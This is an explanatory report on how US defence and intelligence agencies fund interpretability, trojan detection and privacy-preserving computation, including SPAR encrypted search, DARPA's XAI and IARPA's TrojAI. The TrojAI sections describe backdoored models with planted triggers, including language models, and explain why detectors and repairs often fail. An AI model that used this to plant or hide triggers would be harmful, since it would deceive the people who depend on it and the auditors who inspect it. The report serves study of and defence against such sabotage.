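# Defence and intelligence funding of research that limits state power over AI

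## What it means for a security agency to fund limits on the state

Defence and intelligence agencies pay for much of the research on interpretability, verification and privacy-preserving computation. Interpretability research studies why an AI model behaves as it does. Verification lets one party check another's claim about a weapon, a computation or an AI system without trusting the other party. Privacy-preserving computation draws an answer from data while limiting what anyone learns about the data. Governments want these tools for their own work, but courts, legislatures, citizens and treaty partners could use many of them to check what governments do, so the agencies are paying for research that might one day restrain them.

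One example is Security and Privacy Assurance Research (SPAR), a programme on searching encrypted records that ran from 2011 to 2014. It was run by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. *Blind Seer*, a May 2014 paper by Pappas, Krell and colleagues, describes one of the systems SPAR paid for. It begins with an agency that wants to look for particular people in an airline's passenger lists. The agency cannot show the airline a classified question, so the usual solution, backed by legislation, is to make the airline hand over the lists.

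Under Blind Seer, the airline instead gives an encrypted, searchable copy of its records to a separate index server. The agency sends an encrypted question, and a "query checker" tests whether the policy allows the question without reading it. If the question passes, the agency receives the matching records and the keys to decrypt them. Otherwise it receives nothing. The airline does not learn what the agency asked, and the agency learns very little about people whose records did not match.

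The policy could come from a court. Another SPAR team, from IBM and the University of California at Irvine, worked on a version in which the data's owner enforces an authorisation without learning its terms. *Outsourced Symmetric Private Information Retrieval* (Jarecki, Jutla and colleagues, 2013) describes this as "a setting that arises in court-issued search warrants". Brown University's *Are Compliance and Privacy Always at Odds?* describes a similar arrangement between a phone company, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the court that oversees US foreign-intelligence surveillance. The court signs the queries it approves with a secret digital key, and the phone company can check the signature with the matching public key.

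### Why an agency would pay for this

Pappas and colleagues argued that letting an agency fetch only the data it needs would calm public unease about large collections of personal data, and would also let the agency search data that it could not legally obtain whole. So limiting each search may also allow the agency to search in many more places.

Public consent soon became urgent as the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records came under attack. In January 2014, President Obama ordered officials to propose ways of finding suspects' calls without the government holding the records. *U.S. launches five research teams to develop covert data mining technology* (Braun, 2014) reports that an intelligence spokesman confirmed SPAR was relevant to the phone-records programme but cautioned that it might be some time before anyone used it. SPAR had begun more than two years before Obama's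 order, so IARPA did not start it in response to the controversy.

Secrecy may better explain why agencies fund this research. IARPA's *Security and Privacy Assurance Research (SPAR)* explains that when a question is too sensitive to reveal to the company holding the data, agencies often request all the data and search it in a secure facility. The copied data then goes out of date, needs costly controls and may leak. Encrypted search hides what the agency is looking for from the company and most people's records from the agency, so it can fairly be called both "privacy assurance" and "covert data mining".

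Security agencies have other motives for funding other tools. Armed forces need to know when they can rely on their own AI. Around 2020 CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warned that gaps in research on trust between people and machines could prevent the US military from gaining the speed and endurance it hoped for. In its review of the defence budget, 11 of 287 AI-related research components mentioned the word "trust", though counting a word is a crude measure and the figure is old. Governments also want to detect rivals' cheating on arms agreements, which usually means accepting methods that would detect their own.

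Officials have also argued from principle. In 2014 NITRD, the programme that coordinates US government computing research, published a survey of federal privacy research. In it, IARPA described the ability to deal with other people without needless disclosure as a key enabler of free speech, religion, association and the press.

Critics doubt that such statements describe the funding's effects. In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) studied 7,187 US Department of Defense solicitations, which are public documents setting out what research an agency wants and on what terms. They argued that calls for "basic research" enlist academics in a military agenda while giving them "moral wiggle room" to think of their work as unconnected with war. One example is a 2024 fellowship that invited "blue sky" research but required it to relate to long-term national security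 needs.

Solicitations show only what an agency hoped to buy, and Widder and colleagues acknowledged that studying the contracts it later awarded would deepen their analysis. They also described academics and the military as enlisting each other, since academic fashions shape what the military asks for. Their close readings mostly concern battlefield AI, so their argument applies only partly to privacy research.

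Daniel Weitzner of MIT, a former White House technology official, had a more practical doubt about SPAR. He told Braun that no technique could guarantee that intelligence agencies saw only the records they were supposed to see, and that someone would still have to oversee how they used the data.

### Operator control and outside control

An agency's motive for funding a tool is hard to establish from documents, and a tool bought for selfish reasons may still restrain the agency. It is easier to identify who gains control from the tool. It may increase *operator control*, which is the ability of the body running an AI system to understand, predict and direct it, or *outside control*, which is the ability of courts, legislatures, citizens or other states to check or limit what the state does with AI and data.

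If an agency writes the policy for an encrypted search system and runs the query checker, the system helps managers stop their own analysts from leaking information or snooping. If a court writes the policy and an independent body runs the checker, the same software limits the agency. Fuller, Mitchell and colleagues, who evaluated the programme at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, stressed in *Security and Privacy Assurance Research (SPAR) Pilot Final Report* (2015) that the server holding the encrypted records must not coordinate with either the data's owner or the agency searching it. The cryptography does not supply this independence, so the parties have to find an independent body and agree on it.

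The method also removes a check that exists today. A phone company can now read a request and object to it or fight it in court, but under this method it never sees the request and can rely only on the policy.

Interpretability has the same double use. In March 2010 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) asked researchers for a "smart camera" that robotic ground vehicles could carry on surveillance missions. According to Widder and colleagues, the solicitation, for a programme called Mind's Eye, required the camera to recognise actions such as a vehicle approaching a checkpoint, send text alerts about activities of interest, and "explain its reasoning by displaying relevant video segments". The camera also had to predict what would happen next. In one illustration, the software should predict that a boy carrying an object towards a soldier will hand it over.

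Suppose such a camera instead raises an alarm about the boy, and the soldier fires. Operator control means that the soldier's unit can play the video segment, learn that the software mistook an ordinary box for a threat, and then adjust the camera or trust it less. Outside control means that a court or a legislative inquiry could use the same segment to test whether the alarm justified the shot. If it could also run the camera on scenes of its own choosing, it could find out how often such mistakes happen. Outside control needs no change to the software, but it depends on who holds the camera and its records, who may choose the tests and who sees the output. If an army releases only the segments that favour it, outsiders cannot check its explanation.

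The segment shows what was in front of the camera when the alarm went off, but very little about the computation between the camera and the alarm. Outsiders would also need evidence that this footage triggered the alarm.

### Who pays, and on what terms

DARPA funds ambitious, high-risk research for the US Department of Defense. IARPA does the same for the intelligence agencies, and *ESPADA* (Jarecki, Tsudik and colleagues, 2011) introduced it to cryptographers as "like DARPA but for Intelligence". The NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, does and funds research in cryptography. The Air Force Research Laboratory, the Office of Naval Research and the Army Research Office fund work of interest to their own services. In the United Kingdom, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory carries out and commissions research for the Ministry of Defence. GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, supports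 academic work in mathematics and cyber security.

US agencies mostly pay outside researchers through contracts, grants and cooperative agreements. Under federal law, the government uses a contract to buy something for its own use. A grant supports work that serves a public purpose, and the agency expects to stay largely out of it. A cooperative agreement has the same purpose, but agency staff expect to take a substantial part in the work.

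Much of the research on privacy has been done under contract. In 2015 a Navy office, acting for DARPA, awarded the research institute SRI International $8.5 million for a privacy programme called Brandeis, according to Defense One's *DARPA hires SRI to spearhead data privacy program* (2015). MIT Lincoln Laboratory evaluated SPAR under an Air Force contract and delivered its report with "unlimited rights", which let the government use, copy and pass on the material as it likes. An agency that buys research this way can specify the product in detail without taking on any duty to use it.

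The Department of Defense also sorts its research by budget category. Basic research, category 6.1, is defined by the department as systematic study aimed at greater knowledge without specific applications or products in mind. Applied research, category 6.2, aims to meet a recognised need. Both overlap heavily with "fundamental research", which US policy ordinarily leaves researchers free to publish. Using 2022 figures, Widder and colleagues put the two categories together at under 10% of the department's research and development money, with basic research getting about a third as much as applied. Most of the rest went on prototypes and operational systems.

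The Defense Department's share of all federal research money is a poor guide to its weight in universities. Defense accounted for half of federal research and development commitments in fiscal 2024, according to *Federal R&D Obligations Increased 4.4% in FY 2024* from NCSES, the US government's centre for science statistics. The preliminary figure for 2025 is about 48%. Defense's share of federally funded university research was only 16% in fiscal 2024, but NCSES's *Federally financed higher education R&D expenditures* shows that this share varies greatly by field. In computer science, Defense paid more than the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main civilian funder of the subject.

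| Fiscal 2024 | Federal total | Defense | NSF |
|---|---|---|---|
| All federal research and development commitments | $194.2bn | $97.9bn (50%) | $7.0bn (4%) |
| University research, all fields | $64.6bn | $10.2bn (16%) | $7.2bn (11%) |
| Computer and information sciences | $2.60bn | $1.15bn (44%) | $0.91bn (35%) |
| Electrical, electronic and communications engineering | $3.23bn | $1.94bn (60%) | $0.57bn (18%) |
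| Mathematics and statistics | $0.73bn | $0.20bn (28%) | $0.27bn (37%) |

NITRD found in 2014 that federal agencies spent roughly $77 million a year on privacy research. DARPA, IARPA, the NSA and the Air Force and Navy research bodies supplied $34 million of that, and NSF supplied $25 million. No comparable breakdown exists for interpretability or verification.

Intelligence spending is harder to track. The survey of federal commitments leaves out the CIA and the NSA. Braun could not find out what SPAR cost because the law exempts the intelligence director's office from disclosing detailed budget figures.

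Research appears to be growing more reliant on defence money. The president's budget proposal for fiscal 2026 would have raised Defense's share of federal research and development to 62%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding*, although $37.1 billion of Defense's $112.9 billion depended on supplemental funds. Congress has since passed its own appropriations, so that share shows only what the administration wanted. On the civilian side, *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds* (Quinn, 2026) reported that NSF was more than a billion dollars behind on its grants shortly before the fiscal year ended in September 2026. At Penn State (2026), total research spending rose by $32.2 million in 2025–26 while funding for the university's largely defence-funded Applied Research Laboratory rose by $48.2 million, which implies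 that research spending elsewhere in the university fell.

### Questions, answers and use

Arguments about this money often conflate three questions: whether the funder changes which questions researchers ask, which answers they publish, and which tools the state uses. Evidence on one is little help in answering the others, because an agency could set a narrow agenda but let researchers publish everything, or pay for a good tool and never use it. In the case of SPAR, the three questions have different answers.

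IARPA clearly influenced the research questions. Pappas and colleagues noted that it had suggested many of the privacy and functional requirements that their system met. Hiding a query from the data's owner matters a great deal to an agency with classified queries, but much less to a passenger whose records it searches. NSF told NITRD that proposals from academics drove its privacy research "bottom-up", and its projects included the economics of privacy and privacy as a social and psychological idea. NITRD grouped the security agencies' projects under "privacy as an extension of security". Still, private database search was an open problem that cryptographers had worked on before SPAR, and some would probably have continued without IARPA.

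Publication seems less of a concern. The Blind Seer paper appeared at a leading security conference, and the Defense Department's archive holds a copy marked for unlimited public distribution. The IBM and Irvine team also published. These papers cannot show whether a funder held back other work, since withheld work would leave little public trace. They also don't resolve the complaint from Widder and colleagues, which is about the research agenda.

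Government staff piloted the SPAR systems in July 2015. Fuller and colleagues reported that the staff completed most of their tasks and found the speed acceptable, though the software could not handle some advanced searches and sometimes blocked valid ones. They judged the technology ready for "a very limited use case" and called for more research and development before wider use.

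## Interpretability research and the search for hidden behaviour in AI models

While SPAR helped agencies search other people's records, DARPA and IARPA have also paid for research on the AI models that agencies run themselves. DARPA's Explainable AI programme (XAI), which ran from about 2017 to 2021, looked for ways to explain a model's behaviour to its users. IARPA's TrojAI programme, which produced its final report in January 2026, looked for sabotage in the form of hidden behaviour that someone has planted in a model and can trigger later. Both programmes mainly aimed to help operators control their models, though outsiders could in principle use much of the resulting work.

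### What DARPA asked for

*DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describes a trade-off between accuracy and explainability. A decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of simple questions, is easy to follow. A deep neural network is often more accurate, but nobody can read its reasons from its internal numbers. DARPA wanted methods that were easier to explain and still performed well. It defined explainable systems as ones that can explain their rationale to a human user, describe their strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they will behave in future.

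Eleven research teams tried three strategies. Some altered neural networks so that they learned features people could recognise. Some built models with a more readable structure, such as a model of causes and effects. Others treated the original model as a black box, recording its outputs for many inputs and fitting a simpler model that roughly matched it. This last strategy, "model induction", is the most promising for outsiders because it requires only permission to run the model. A twelfth team studied the psychology of explanation.

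Gunning and Aha said the explanations were for users such as an intelligence analyst, who has to decide what to report when software flags activity in huge collections of video and other material, with many false alarms. Another intended user was an operator who sends out an autonomous vehicle and must decide which future missions to trust it with. All of DARPA's measures concerned whether such users liked the explanation, understood the system, did their task better and trusted the system when they should.

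Turek's slide presentation from late in the programme, *Explainable AI (XAI)*, added policymakers and regulators, who need to know that a system's pattern of decisions is defensible and follows the rules. Their needs differ from the analyst's. An explanation that helps an analyst dismiss one false alarm may be of little use to a court that wants to know how many people the software has wrongly flagged.

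### Testing explanations on people

Researchers often do not test explainable AI on people, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory. DARPA made such tests a central part of its XAI programme and appointed the Naval Research Laboratory to evaluate them.

The evaluation plan compared four conditions. In the first three, people did a task using the explainable system with no explanations, with an explanation for every recommendation or action, or with only partial explanations, which helped show which features mattered. In the fourth, they used a leading conventional system that could not provide explanations. Comparing the first two conditions isolates the effect of the explanations, and comparison with the fourth shows whether the explainable system as a whole is better than what people could have used anyway.

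The tests also had to distinguish justified trust from mere confidence, since a good explanation of a bad model ought to make people trust it less. An experiment from before XAI shows how this can work. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*, a method that explains a single prediction by varying the input slightly and fitting a simple model to the changes in the output. They deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, so the classifier learned to detect snow.

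Ribeiro and colleagues then showed 27 graduate students ten of the classifier's predictions, two of them wrong. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible clue. After the students saw LIME's explanations of the same predictions, only three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The students had all studied machine learning, though, and snow is easy to spot once an explanation points to it.

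A later test with fraud analysts was less encouraging. Researchers writing for AIhub gave the analysts explanations from LIME and two similar methods as they checked real online purchases. The analysts' decisions were no better than when they saw only the model's prediction.

XAI's own studies had about 12,700 participants, of whom 10,800 took part unsupervised, for example on crowdsourcing sites. Turek reported that people preferred systems that gave explanations, but that explanations improved their performance only when the task was hard enough for them to need help. Explanations helped more when the AI was wrong, particularly in unusual cases. They could also get in the way, because interpreting them took effort. Letting users give the system advice raised their trust significantly more than explanations alone. Turek gives no sizes for most of these effects, so it is hard to judge how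 much an agency would gain in practice.

Developers and operators got some of the clearest benefits. A team at Berkeley used explanation techniques to check whether an image classifier was relying on the right evidence, and raised its accuracy in telling apart similar aircraft from 87.5% to 88.9%. In a study of collapsed lungs, radiologists who saw example-based explanations were better at predicting the algorithm's answer than at identifying the condition. Someone who can predict an algorithm's answers is more likely to know when to overrule it.

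*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021), a paper by one contractor's team, found that many apparently capable AI agents were too brittle to explain. It also found that people formed "fantastically wrong" ideas of how an AI worked and were often slow to give them up. A judge or legislator, who would have much less practice with the system than its operators, could make the same mistake.

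### Defence money behind civilian methods

LIME appeared more than a year before DARPA's XAI programme began, and Gunning and Aha cited it as an example of model induction. DARPA was therefore building on research that it and the Navy had helped to fund.

Some other widely used methods have different mixes of funders. *Network Dissection* (2017) matches individual units in an image-recognition network with things people can name, such as horses or chequered patterns. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME, which uses evidence about where a language model stores a fact to change the stored fact.

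The third, SHAP, comes from *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) and uses a rule from game theory to divide the credit for a prediction among the inputs. In one of the paper's examples, three men answer 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly and share a $5 prize, set by their best score. The rule calculates how much each man adds to the prize when he joins the group, averaged over every order in which the three could join. This gives them $3, $2 and nothing.

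| Method | Security-agency funding acknowledged | Other funding acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| LIME (Ribeiro and colleagues) | Office of Naval Research; DARPA, as co-sponsor of a research centre | Semiconductor industry, through the same centre |
| Network Dissection (*Network Dissection*) | Defense Department fellowship, paid for by the Office of Naval Research | NSF, MIT, Toyota, Google, Amazon, Facebook |
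| SHAP (*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*) | None | NSF, National Institutes of Health, American Cancer Society |
| ROME (Meng and colleagues) | DARPA, through XAI and a second programme | Open Philanthropy, Israel Science Foundation, Azrieli Foundation |

Defence money helped fund three of these four methods. However, four famous papers are not a representative sample. Acknowledgements also rarely give amounts, so they cannot show whether the research would have happened without that money. SHAP is evidence that civilian and charitable funders can support a comparable method on their own.

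XAI's support for ROME is a little surprising, because DARPA had built the programme around intelligence analysis and autonomous vehicles, while Meng and colleagues studied how language models recall facts, such as what Pierre Curie worked on. This suggests that researchers had some freedom within the programme. Meng and colleagues released their code for anyone to use, but warned that people could abuse the technique to add misinformation to a model. Outsiders may want to check an operator's power to find and change the facts a model recalls.

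### How TrojAI tested its detectors

A model with a planted trojan behaves normally until its input contains a trigger the saboteur chose. IARPA's *TrojAI* gives the example of software that distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their clothing, but treats anyone with a military patch as a civilian. IARPA was concerned that organisations often get their models from companies or public websites and cannot see how the developers trained them, so it asked for software that could inspect a finished model before use.

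IARPA published its solicitation in May 2019 and started the programme in 2020. Two years later it expanded the programme to include repairing models as well as detecting trojans. The main contractors were the chip designer Arm, the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton and SRI International. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government body that develops measurements and standards, ran the tests with help from three other laboratories.

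*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the programme's final report, describes the testing in detail. For each round, the evaluators prepared three sets of models, some clean and some with trojans. They published the training set so that contestants could develop their detectors, and kept the test set on NIST's machines. Contestants submitted their software, which ran on those machines without internet access and estimated the probability that each model contained a trojan. The evaluators also withheld the third set, which they used to check whether contestants had tuned their detectors too closely to the test set over repeated attempts.

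NIST posted the scores on a public leaderboard (Majurski, Juba and colleagues, *Trojan Detection Evaluation*, 2020). Teams without an IARPA contract could also enter. The rounds began with image classifiers in 2020 and later covered language, game-playing agents, malware detection and, by 2024, large language models.

Contestants did not receive the test models because they might have studied them by hand, and IARPA wanted automatic detection. The evaluators made the task harder over time by publishing fewer training models. In some later rounds, contestants got only one clean training model and one with a trojan.

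NIST had to correct its scoring rule. It first ranked detectors by cross-entropy, which for each model is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the detector gave to the correct answer. The penalty is about 2.3 for a detector that puts 90% on the wrong answer, about 9.2 at 99.99%, and infinite at 100%. Teams therefore spent much time adjusting and capping their probabilities, which did little to help them find trojans.

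NIST later made ROC-AUC the main measure. This is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen model with a trojan higher than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector has a ROC-AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

### What the detectors could do

The contestants settled on two main approaches. In *weight analysis*, a detector calculates statistics from a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) without running the model, then compares them with statistics from models known to be clean or sabotaged. This is fast and works best on small models when there are plenty of examples for comparison. In large models, the traces of a trojan become too faint to stand out.

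*Trigger inversion* works backwards from the misbehaviour by searching for something that reliably makes the model go wrong when added to ordinary inputs. Anything it finds is a candidate trigger. The search takes much more computing power, but Reese and colleagues judged it "arguably the most successful approach" in the competition, especially as models grew.

A perfect score on one set of models does not guarantee a good score on another. In the April 2024 round on large language models, the best detectors from four teams all scored a perfect 1.0. The evaluators then tried them on 12 models left out of the official test because the triggers did not work reliably enough. Performance varied widely, and the worst of the four detectors did about as well as guessing. Twelve models is a small sample, however, and in a similar test on question-answering models from 2023, the median score fell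 by less than 0.05.

The evaluators also tested a simple interpretability method, the linear probe, on 40 language models. They averaged a model's internal activity on inputs that set off a trojan, then subtracted the average for all other inputs. This gave them a direction in the space of possible activity, and they classified each new input by how far its activity lay along that direction. The best probe for each trojan had an average ROC-AUC of 0.935, and the signal had usually reached its full strength by about the fourth of the models' 32 layers. But the evaluators already knew the triggers and built the probes from inputs that contained them. Someone inspecting an unfamiliar model would have to find the trigger first.

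In a joint project between XAI and TrojAI, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built a tool that let users explore a suspect image classifier and test possible triggers. Turek reported that, as of September 2020, a person using this tool did better than the automated systems alone. The rules of TrojAI's own contest kept people away from the test models, so entrants could not inspect them in this way.

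Repair proved harder than detection. NIST scored repairs by "fidelity", the share of the trigger's success that a repair removes multiplied by the share of the model's ability that it preserves. In an October 2024 round on language models, the best entry scored 0.52, while a template program that NIST supplied scored 0.45.

Even the 0.52 may overstate the best entry's success. After its repairs, triggers in the sabotaged models still worked about 66% of the time. Including clean models, which had no triggers to remove, probably raised the overall score. Another entry cut the triggers' success rate to about 41%, but its repaired models scored only 25% on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, no better than guessing.

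### The failures that IARPA published

Reese and colleagues reported several problems with detecting and removing trojans. Detectors that worked in one domain, such as images, often failed in another, such as language, and teams had to do a lot of work to adapt them. Within a domain, many detectors were very sensitive to how the evaluators had trained the models. After a repair, nobody could be certain that the trojan was completely gone.

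They also found that clean models could contain "natural" trojans. A model may learn on its own to associate cows with grass, much as the husky classifier learned to look for snow, and an attacker may be able to exploit that shortcut like a planted trigger. These flaws caused false alarms throughout the programme. They would also make it harder to hold anyone responsible for a trojan, because finding a trigger does not prove that someone put it there.

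Reese and colleagues gave their strongest warning about large language models, which they called "a security crisis". They wrote that the number of possible inputs and the subtlety of newer attacks had made traditional detection obsolete and computationally infeasible. The perfect scores of April 2024 were for a much easier problem than the one agencies now face. Every trojan in that round used a fixed string of text as its trigger, and the programme largely left out models with more than seven billion parameters, whereas many language models now have tens or hundreds of billions.

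IARPA did not have to publish all this. While the evaluators were still writing their final report, SIGNAL Media reported in *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves 'Massive Scientific Impact'* that it "may or may not be publicly released". Kristopher Reese, the programme manager, told the magazine that the teams had already produced more than 150 publications. These publications and the final report are good evidence that IARPA did not insist on a success story. The public leaderboard also made it harder for the agency or its contractors to exaggerate results.

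IARPA may still have had some influence as the funder. The unfavourable findings were not especially bad for the agency, since they strengthen the case for further spending on AI security, which Reese and colleagues recommended. They also embarrassed no one in particular, because the evaluators made the test models for the purpose and the failures expose no weakness in any system that an intelligence agency actually uses. A finding that exposed such a weakness would have been a much harder test of IARPA's willingness to publish.

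IARPA also chose which threat TrojAI would study, namely an adversary sabotaging a model that someone else, such as a US agency, then acquires. Citizens might worry more about a government planting hidden behaviour in a model, perhaps to make it favour certain people or obey secret instructions. The same detectors might find such behaviour, but someone outside the government would have to be able to run them.

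### Who can use the results

Reese told SIGNAL Media that the researchers assumed access to a model's weights when they developed their detection techniques. An agency can make this access a condition of buying a model. A court, a legislative committee or a treaty partner would usually have to ask the agency or the developer for it, and either might refuse on grounds of secrecy. Without the weights, an auditor can do little with most of what TrojAI produced.

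LIME and the general version of SHAP, two methods for explaining a model's predictions, need only the ability to run the model on altered inputs, so a court could use them on a surveillance system without seeing how it works inside. But they explain only the predictions that someone chooses to examine, so an auditor may never come across a trojan's trigger if it is rare.

Models whose developers publish the weights are an exception, since anyone can scan them. NIST has also released many of TrojAI's models and datasets, and people outside the programme have used them. According to Reese, the Alan Turing Institute in Britain used the data to develop a kind of firewall for AI agents that learn by trial and error. These releases mostly help other organisations protect and control their own models, and don't give anyone new power to inspect the US government's models.

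Reese hoped someone would set up an equivalent of Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-safety body, to test AI models before use and help the government judge what companies offered it. A similar laboratory could inspect the government's own models if a legislature gave it the authority and access. It would need to explain its findings to non-specialists.

Triggers recovered from a model can also be hard for people to recognise. TrojAI's evaluators used image-generating AI to make clearer pictures of the blurry triggers that their software had recovered from an image classifier, and entered the method in a 2024 competition. The organisers asked 100 people to identify each trigger from a list of eight options. The method came second overall. From its pictures, 92% of people recognised a clownfish but only 3% recognised an apple, below the 12.5% expected from guessing.

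## Privacy-preserving computation paid for by defence and intelligence agencies

Privacy-preserving computation may let outsiders check some of what a government does even if that government will not hand over its models or records. DARPA and IARPA have funded research on these techniques for more than a decade, and the results include tools for conducting surveillance and for overseeing it.

### Three ways to compute on private data

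*Homomorphic encryption* lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it. The owner encrypts the data and sends it to, say, a cloud company. The company computes on the encrypted values and returns an encrypted answer, which only the holder of the secret key can read.

A toy cipher shows how someone can multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. It encrypts a number by raising it to the power 3, dividing by 23 and keeping the remainder. This turns 2 into 8, and 3 into 4 (because 3³ is 27). Someone who sees only the 8 and the 4 can multiply them to get 32, then divide by 23 and keep the remainder, 9. The owner decrypts 9 by raising it to the power 15, dividing by 23 and keeping the remainder. The result is 6, which is 2 times 3.

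This cipher is far too small to be secure, and it can only multiply. Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) can both add and multiply, and a program can build any other calculation from those two operations. The cryptographer Craig Gentry published the first FHE scheme in 2009.

Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) lets a data owner use a cloud company's computers without trusting the company to keep the data secret, but the owner must still trust it to do the right calculation unless it also supplies a proof that it did. Whoever holds the key can decrypt the original data as well as the answer, so a system for searching citizens' records protects them only if the searching agency does not hold the whole key.

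*Secure multiparty computation* (MPC) lets several parties combine their secret data and learn only an agreed result. Suppose two judges want to publish the total number of surveillance orders they have signed, but not their separate figures. The first judge signed 4 and splits this into 10, −9 and 3. The second signed 7 and splits it into −5, 20 and −8. Each judge sends one piece to each of three higher courts. Each court adds the two pieces it received and publishes the sum. The three sums are 5, 11 and −5, which add up to the total of 11.

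No single court learns either judge's figure, provided the judges choose the pieces at random from a large enough range. If all three courts pooled their pieces, they could work out both figures, so at least one court has to refuse to share its pieces. Everyone also has to trust the judges to enter the true figures.

Even a correct total can give secrets away. The first judge can subtract 4 from 11 and learn that the second signed 7 orders. *Differential privacy* deals with this problem by adding randomness, so that the published result is almost as likely whether or not any one person's record is in the data. A method *M* is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one person's record, and any set *S* of possible results,

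Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*]

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives more privacy but a less accurate answer. If ε were zero, the data would have no effect on the result.

For example, a survey might ask 1,000 people whether they attended a banned protest. Each person privately tosses a coin. On heads, they answer truthfully. On tails, they toss again and say yes for heads and no for tails. Someone who attended therefore says yes with probability 3/4, and someone who did not says yes with probability 1/4. Each answer is at most three times as likely from one group as from the other, so e^ε is 3 and ε is about 1.1.

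If 200 people attended, about 350 will say yes. The analyst subtracts the 250 yeses expected if nobody had attended and doubles the remaining 100 or so to estimate that about 200 attended, but any one person's yes is only weak evidence that they did.

Nobody in this survey has to trust the people running it. Cryptographers call this the *local* model. In the *central* model, a trusted organisation collects the true answers and adds random noise only to the total. With the same ε and the usual kind of noise, its typical error is just over 1 person, compared with about 27 for the coin tosses, so organisations have a strong practical reason to collect the true answers.

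### What the programmes paid for

By 2013, DARPA was supporting cryptographers through its PROCEED programme (Programming Computation on Encrypted Data), and IARPA was funding SPAR. By 2015, DARPA was also funding its Brandeis privacy programme.

A later DARPA programme, Data Protection in Virtual Environments (DPRIVE), aims to overcome the main practical obstacle to FHE, its slowness. Intel's *Encrypted Computing* describes the goal as making encrypted computing practical on a large scale. Intel, one of the contractors, has designed a chip called Heracles for this purpose. According to an Intel announcement carried by TechPowerUp, the company planned to judge its progress by training and running AI models on encrypted data. Microsoft joined the project, and the two companies planned to work on international standards.

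On today's ordinary processors, a calculation using fully homomorphic encryption can take thousands or tens of thousands of times longer than the same calculation on unencrypted data, according to an article quoted on Slashdot. The Stack's *Is fully homomorphic encryption cryptography's holy grail inching closer to mainstream use* reported in 2026 that businesses have been reluctant to accept such delays.

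Intel demonstrated its Heracles chip early in 2026, after five years of work. daily.dev's *Intel's Heracles chip speeds up FHE computing* reports that it is 1,074 to 5,547 times faster than one of Intel's best server processors, depending on the task. In the demonstration, the chip answered an encrypted query to verify a ballot in 14 microseconds, while the server processor took 15 milliseconds. At those speeds, 100 million ballots would take the chip 23 minutes and the server processor 17 days.

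These gains are measured against encrypted computing on an ordinary processor, so encrypted computing can still be slower than normal computing. If encryption makes a task 10,000 times slower, then with a 5,000-fold gain the task still takes about twice as long as it would unencrypted, and with a 1,000-fold gain it takes ten times as long. These figures are only a rough guide, since the slowdowns and the gains come from different tasks. Heracles is still a prototype (ITdaily, *Intel Heracles chip keeps your secrets*), but several start-ups are building rival chips, so the technology has moved beyond theory.

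### Finding the robbers' phones

For narrower questions, researchers can often use a faster method than FHE. One of the best examples starts with the High Country Bandits, two bank robbers whom the FBI was hunting in 2010. Security cameras had not captured their faces, but a witness had seen one of them using a mobile phone.

While investigating a series of bank robberies, the FBI asked phone companies for "tower dumps", which list every phone that connected to a particular mast during a given period. *Privacy in the Dumps* (Lux, 2020) reports that the FBI got 150,000 numbers from four dumps, and that only the robbers' two numbers appeared near all four robberies. *Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance* (Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford, 2016) instead describes three banks and one phone that matched across them. Either way, the FBI received the numbers of nearly 150,000 innocent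 people. Segal and colleagues noted that nobody outside the FBI knew whether it had kept those numbers, investigated their owners or passed them to other agencies.

Two years earlier, the same three researchers had designed a way to find the matching phones while keeping everyone else's number encrypted. Their paper, *Catching Bandits and Only Bandits* (Segal, Ford and Feigenbaum, 2014), was partly a response to the documents about mass surveillance that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked in 2013.

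Their system needs several government agencies, each with its own secret key. Segal and colleagues suggested three, to match the three branches of government. A store holds the phone numbers from each tower, and every number carries one layer of encryption for each agency. This encryption is random, so the same phone looks different in each list and nobody can match the entries. The search then goes as follows:

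1. The first agency removes its own layer from every entry. It replaces the layer with one from a second cipher, using a temporary key, and passes the lists on.
2. The other agencies do the same. The second cipher is not random, so once all the layers have changed, identical phone numbers look identical.
3. The agencies compare the lists. They can now see how many phones appear in all of them, but not which phones these are.
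4. If there are far more matches than expected, any agency can delete its temporary key, and nobody can then read the results. Otherwise, the agencies decrypt the matching entries and leave the rest alone.

This works because the agencies can add and remove their layers in any order. The second cipher raises numbers to a secret power, like the toy cipher above. Raising 5 to the power 3 and then the result to the power 7, keeping the remainder after dividing by 23 each time, gives 14, and so does using the power 7 first.

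In 2014, the researchers' program took 116 minutes to process 150,000 records, the number in the robbery case. By 2016, better hardware and parallel processing had cut this to 10.5 minutes, short enough to hardly matter in an investigation that lasts for days. Bulk surveillance involves far more data. Quartz's *Researchers say you can surveil everyone and see only the criminals* mentions an NSA programme that could capture up to 5 billion phone location records a day. If processing time grew in proportion to the number of records, the 2016 machines would need about eight months to process one day's worth. An agency could buy more machines, but the cost gives it some reason to keep its searches narrow.

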